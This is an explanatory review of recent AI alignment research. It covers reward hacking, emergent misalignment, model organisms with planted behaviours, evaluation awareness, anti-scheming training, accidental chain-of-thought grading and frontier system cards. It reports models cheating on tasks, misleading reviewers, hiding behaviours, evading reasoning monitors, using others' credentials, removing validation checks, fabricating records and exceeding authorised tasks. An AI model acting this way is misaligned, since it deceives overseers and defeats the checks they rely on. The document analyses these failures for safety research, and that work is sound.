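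More varied safety training helped, but the most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating is acceptable in this task. The model still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to misbehave elsewhere. The usual explanation is that cheating with permission is compatible with being a well-behaved assistant, so training is less likely to change the model's wider character.

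Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the problem and the remedy, inoculation, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and a cheat would pass. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. On a combined score of ten measures of misbehaviour, models trained without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Inoculation prevented the wider misbehaviour but not the cheating itself.

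Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. This seemed to work, because the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, maintained this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models with no inoculation. The tests of the model's beliefs were therefore a misleading proxy for how it would respond to later training. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misconduct.

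The original finding has been harder to reproduce on other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the prompt contained hints about the cheats, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The four worst of these runs had average misalignment rates of 4.0% to 6.4%. When synthetic documents replaced the hints, one model reached 12.8%, largely because it framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of attempts at one test.

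Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation. In the comments on their post, a reader noted that the prompt asking the model to cheat had produced the highest average misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result. Someone replying agreed that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. That seems right, because a remedy can't show much benefit when there is little misbehaviour to prevent.

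### Repairs that hold only in the tested context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether several remedies removed emergent misalignment or only restricted it to certain contexts. In most experiments, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which on its own makes the models give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. After applying a remedy, they asked standard questions such as how to make a quick buck. They then asked the same questions with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

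| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Say that the insecure code is for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The models had learned to associate the misbehaviour with features of the data, without anyone planting these triggers on purpose. A developer who used only the standard questions would have missed most of it. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes for other dishes. It gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

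Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. With the cue, the fault still appeared in about ten answers out of 2,400 (0.41%), compared with one or two without the cue, so the repair at least partly worked.

After inoculation, the fault can return when a prompt contains wording similar to the inoculation prompt. In one experiment, 90 of the training examples gave personal details that matched Hitler's biography. When asked their name in the format of those examples, models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers when tested without that prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when it was included. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected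 characters brought the persona back in some models.

These examples came from a fixed dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. When GPT-4.1 learned to tell obvious lies by training on answers it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time with the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 22% when another model had written the training answers. With similar or opposite prompts, it no longer gave any misaligned answers. Anthropic's use of inoculation may therefore leave less misalignment behind than most of these experiments suggest, but this result gives no reason to assume that it leaves none.

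### Agents that search for repairs

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents choose the repairs. (The study also appeared under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) An earlier agent from Anthropic's fellowship programme, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. The new study covered ten failures and tested the repairs more thoroughly.

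Chen and colleagues chose small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that already did badly on public tests, rather than planting failures themselves. The models' faults were measurable from the start, which makes the task easier than repairing a hidden failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Test withheld from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback in a new dataset |
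| Jailbreaks | Obeys a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar set of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful action for needless advantage | New text-based games |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false, under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries for consistency |
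| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Cases under European privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others, each running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on a single failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result and posted it for the others to build on. This process searches over whole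 training methods by score alone.

The agents were not allowed to train on test data or on answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used the target model's own answers. For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score well. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 60% on a second and none on a third would have an average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero.

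The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising but never saw the test questions, and they didn't know a withheld benchmark existed. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents difficult conversations and a judge grades the replies. They had used the withheld benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so Petri was the cleaner final test.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the withheld benchmark. The methods the researchers selected also did better in almost every Petri comparison, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

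#### How much of the gain was real

The variety of benchmarks mattered. When the agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three similar experiments on jailbreaks also produced almost no average improvement on benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimised for.

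Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a better repair. The original model scored 7.5 for deception on Petri, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard raised this to 8.1, one near the middle lowered it to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top brought no measurable benefit on this test. The results for prompt injection were similar, but the researchers tested only four methods for each failure.

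Anthropic's summary says that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The capability check couldn't reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capabilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

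Refusing more requests was another way to raise the score. In a separate week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, and Petri provided the score. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the researchers rejected it. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The check worked because the researchers had anticipated excessive refusal and could measure it.

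The agents sometimes cheated as well. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 attempts an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In ten it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The researchers excluded these attempts, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

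#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

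The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it by luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the comparison as direct. Anthropic's headline figures for deception are that the agents closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%, but the first figure is for the agents' best methods and the second is for the average human idea. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests that the best human proposal closed well over half the gap.

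In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution, which used about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the experiment used Petri both to guide the search and to measure the final result, so it lacked the separate test that made the main study persuasive.

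The researchers list other limits. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for behaviour in real use, some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and nobody tested whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They might not, since de la Fuente and Conmy found that later training can erase a desirable behaviour. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

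### Training against one detector and testing the others

A developer who trains on one test and keeps another in reserve needs to know whether the two miss the same failures. A participant in an online discussion of this problem proposed testing this with AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. Researchers would train a model against one of several methods for detecting a behaviour, then measure how often the model still showed the behaviour and how well the other methods detected the remaining cases.

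These invented figures illustrate how to interpret the results when researchers train against method A and keep method B in reserve:

| Outcome | Model shows the behaviour | A detects it | B detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Repair | 4% | 80% | 70% |
| Concealment from A only | 38% | 10% | 68% |
| Concealment from both | 38% | 10% | 15% |

If training on A conceals the behaviour only from A, a developer can still rely on B. If it conceals the behaviour from both, a good result on B is little evidence that the behaviour is gone. This experiment would measure how far the errors of two tests overlap, which the earlier probability calculations had to assume.

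Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest result comes from how Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench. They planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model, including flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. Because many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, the researchers trained all of them not to confess. One method trained the model to imitate evasive answers, and a stronger method, KTO, also penalised confessions.

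An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour with various tools. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the most successful tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue outside the chat format. Among models trained on documents, that tool's success rate fell only slightly, from 86.6% after the weaker training against confession to 82.6% after the stronger training. Tools that examine or alter a model's internals were on average 6.7 percentage points better than ordinary chat after the weaker training, but 3.5 points worse after the stronger training.

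Training against direct questions can therefore leave one detection method almost intact while making others less useful. This covers only half of the proposed experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to preserve the behaviours, so they included examples of them in the training against confession. Their results therefore can't show whether penalising a detector's warnings would have removed the behaviours. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment, which trained with one probe and tested others, is closer to the proposed design, but its detectors were all similar and the toxicity was visible in the text.

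### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

Golechha and colleagues argue that a model organism is more informative if its fault arises in a way that could happen in real training. By this standard, the reward-hacking experiments are better than *Sleeper Agents*, because documents about cheating could easily end up in a model's training data. However, researchers can plant a backdoor reliably, while emergent misalignment appeared strongly in some models and hardly at all in others.

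Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that developed over all of training might be more spread out. Planting a fault can also damage the model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and colleagues, 2026) examined two published collections of such models and found that their chat quality and the naturalness of their reasoning had often fallen substantially. Measures of general quality predicted how well interpretability methods recovered the planted behaviour, so a method might succeed or fail because of how researchers built the model.

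AuditBench provides the most direct evidence that the method of planting matters. Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger kind, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Results that vary this much between two ways of planting the same behaviour may not carry over to a fault that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models built in many different ways, since nobody knows which best resembles a future frontier model.

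## Records from frontier models

Companies don't plant faults in models they are about to release, so there is no record of what a model's faults are or what triggers them. They can check a repair only by using other scores, watching the model in use, or investigating incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic report many of these checks in *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. A card may combine a measurement, such as how often the model broke a rule in a test, with a conclusion about the model's dispositions. People outside the company can rarely repeat the measurement.

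### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of the episode.

OpenAI tunes each update by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The company tests many small changes separately and then merges the promising ones. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how current the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

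Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change moves a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to user ratings, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.82. A second change of the same size would also look harmless by itself. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.80.

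The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal that had already shaped the model, so this test was a poor check on a model that had learned to please people. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

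OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it was convinced from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The rollback didn't depend on a new score, because people had already used the older version and OpenAI knew roughly how it behaved. The company's explanation of the cause is less certain, and it calls that explanation an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update, or any results from retraining it without the thumbs signal. Users could see the sycophancy but couldn't check which reward had produced it.

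OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Before then, it had used its deception and hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches.

### Training against covert action

Users soon noticed GPT-4o's flattery, but actions that a model conceals are harder to detect. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). The paper describes an attempt to train models not to *scheme*, which means to pursue unintended goals while hiding them. The researchers couldn't measure scheming directly, so they used the rate of *covert actions* as a proxy. These included secretly breaking a rule or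 deliberately doing badly in a test.

The training method, *deliberative alignment*, teaches a model to recall written principles and reason about them before it acts. Here the principles forbade covert actions and strategic deception. The model first learned from examples whose reasoning applied the principles, then from reinforcement learning in which a grader scored its behaviour against those principles.

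The researchers tested the trained models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and covered more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. They still found misbehaviour in further adversarial testing.

These figures would be misleading if the models had learned to behave well only in tests. The models' written reasoning often showed *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected their behavior, the researchers altered the reasoning so that it contained or lacked this recognition, then let the model continue. Covert actions became rarer with the recognition and more common without it, so the researchers say they can't rule out that awareness explains part of the fall.

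Awareness seems unlikely to explain the whole drop from 13% to 0.4% unless o3 recognised nearly every test after the training. By a rough calculation, it would have to recognise about 97% of them, assuming that it recognised none before the training, that it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that the training changed nothing else. If it recognised only half, its rate in the other half would be 0.8%, still far below 13%. Its written reasoning can't settle how many tests it recognised, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

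The study also found that the share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities. The rise is often misread as a side effect of anti-scheming training, but that run included none. It suggests that ordinary training can make tests less trustworthy even when nobody is tuning against them.

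Apollo Research's involvement makes the result more credible than a company's test of its own work. But Apollo was a partner in the study, and only OpenAI could repeat the training on o3.

### Guessing what a test is for

Awareness does not always make a model look better. In November 2026, OpenAI published a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in similar real situations. The test, called Respecting Warnings, measures whether a model heeds warnings. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the main results:

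| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions being in a test | 57.0–83.7% of cases | 4.6–23.5% of cases |
| Success at respecting warnings | Lower for all six models | Higher by 10.2–37.4 percentage points |

The models often misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, 61.3% when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would mean ignoring the warning.

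A developer who tuned a model to do better on this test might improve only its guesses. If a fifth of attempts moved from the wrong guess to the right one, and the success rate after each kind of guess stayed the same, the score would rise by 7.7 percentage points, but the model would be no more willing to respect a warning in real use. The figures don't prove that the guesses caused the difference, since some scenarios may have been both harder and easier to misread. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

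OpenAI says that its models get better at spotting tests with each generation. They notice inconsistent tool outputs, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. They can also recognize a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools contradict each other. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and use, according to its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026).

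In the audits, AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. These findings show that such failures happen, which a fixed test might never have revealed. However, a search for the worst cases can't show how common the failures are.

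Anthropic has also found more awareness of being tested in its newer models, but reports less effect on behaviour. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. The model's internal activity also appears largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has seen "only modest behavioral effects" so far, though this covers only the effects its researchers could find. The finding doesn't conflict with OpenAI's results, which come from other models and a different test.

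Even the amount of awareness can be in dispute. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 expressed more awareness than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, the automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. It may have been right, but it was choosing between two proxies without a known value to check them against.

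*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that its monitors miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that most of the evaluators belong to the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Afrin and Shihab showed that averaging cannot remove this kind of shared error. The critique offers these points as reasons to be less confident in the card's conclusions and does not claim that the model is unsafe.

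### Reasoning that the graders saw by accident

Much of the evidence about awareness and intent comes from the models' written reasoning, so it matters whether training has rewarded reasoning that looks good. OpenAI says its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The reason for such a rule is that models penalized for revealing a plan to cheat learned to cheat without revealing it, as Baker and colleagues reported.

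In December 2025, Anthropic amended its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Its disclosures about other models show that a company with this policy can still break it by mistake.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases. In the largest, a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. The third case, involving the earlier Opus 4, seems to have resulted from unclear priorities within Anthropic about whether to avoid such training.

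Redwood Research thinks an audit of 100 random inputs to the reward calculation would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contained the model's reasoning, a sample of 100 would include at least one more than 99.9% of the time. But the smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. A more sensitive check would be to change only the reasoning in many recorded episodes and see whether the reward changed.

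Anthropic itself reported the accidental exposure, but its effect on the models is uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the exposure is the main cause. He suspects that the models' reasoning isn't sharply separate from their answers, so rewards for good-looking answers also affect the reasoning. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the reasoning being informative, so the exposure weakened its safety case less than it would have weakened one that depended on monitoring.

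Redwood Research praised OpenAI at the time for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system to detect training on written reasoning, and a scan of past runs showed that some graders had seen the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Letting the graders see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards they gave. *Monitorability*, which OpenAI defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

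Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI and judges that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models. The remaining concern is about rare effects. Suppose a model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scored, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal with almost no change in the average reward or the monitorability score.

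The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, so this scenario would involve 1.5 episodes in 100,000. The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Redwood Research argues that frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny share may involve more training than most experiments on this question. The correct figure weakens that argument but doesn't refute it. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed such statements.

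OpenAI showed the reviewers an early draft and added answers to their most important questions. The reviewers still had to rely on OpenAI's own measurements, and they say the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively. They also point out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a tendency to leave things out could pass to a model whose reasoning no grader ever saw.

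### Fewer warnings from a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. The company had earlier concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Astra's lower monitorability doesn't directly contradict this, because OpenAI has not identified reinforcement learning as the cause, but it makes the earlier finding a poor guide to newer models.

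| What OpenAI measured | What OpenAI inferred |
|---|---|
| Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, in a simulation using over 54,000 internal Codex tasks | Astra is better aligned |
| Astra controls its written reasoning better and includes less incriminating information in it | The developers need audits that go beyond written reasoning |
| When told to evade monitors, Astra underperformed in tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed | Similar models could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions |
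| Investigators saw no evidence of secret messages within ordinary text | The risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning |

The first two measurements need to be read together. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 1% of tasks and the monitor caught 80% of those cases. It would then flag 0.8% of tasks. Astra's flag rate would be half that if it misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 40% of cases. To tell which explanation is right, a developer would need to know how often the monitor catches misbehaviour confirmed by other means.

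The first explanation probably accounts for at least part of the fall. Astra evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to, but that is only weak evidence that it does so in ordinary work. It did better than Sol in other alignment tests. Many serious actions, such as deleting data, leave traces that a monitor can see without reading the model's reasoning. Still, the number of flags can't show how much of the improvement is real if the monitor uses the reasoning at all.

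One outside result contradicts the general claim that Astra is better aligned. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks. The Institute stressed that no real systems were attacked. An overall count of flags can hide this kind of worsening in one area.

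OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers outside alignment tests by the Institute and Apollo Research, and a monitorability test by the Institute. OpenAI has also released some of its own monitorability tests, although some of the tests rely on private data. Outsiders also need access to a model's full reasoning to apply them properly.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in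 these respects.

Mint reports that the model had improved in another way, being less "lazy", or less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. It also reports that OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and staying within authorised limits. A reward for finishing tasks could plausibly produce both changes, since a model that stops to ask for permission finishes fewer tasks. OpenAI has not publicly shown that this was the cause. These accounts also don't give failure rates or the threshold the model missed, so outsiders can't check how close the decision was.

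OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts because the scores were good, but it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of unfavourable tests. Under the argument for selection, a developer should use tests this way. However, OpenAI did not discard the model. It planned to keep it as a base for more reinforcement learning towards later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If OpenAI revises that base until it passes the same tests, the pass will be weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt would have been.

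It isn't clear which later models, if any, OpenAI built from GPT-6.1 Astra. In October, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

According to the passages of that card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released the new models anyway, so either the fault was smaller this time or the company judged it less serious. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors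 of its reasoning in some tests.

thezvi argues that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests tend to become more misleading as models improve. That would follow if awareness mainly raised the scores. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it can also lower them, so the size and even the direction of the error may differ from test to test.

Transluce, an independent research organisation, has arranged to assess how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI. The announcement includes plans for publishing the results but no findings.
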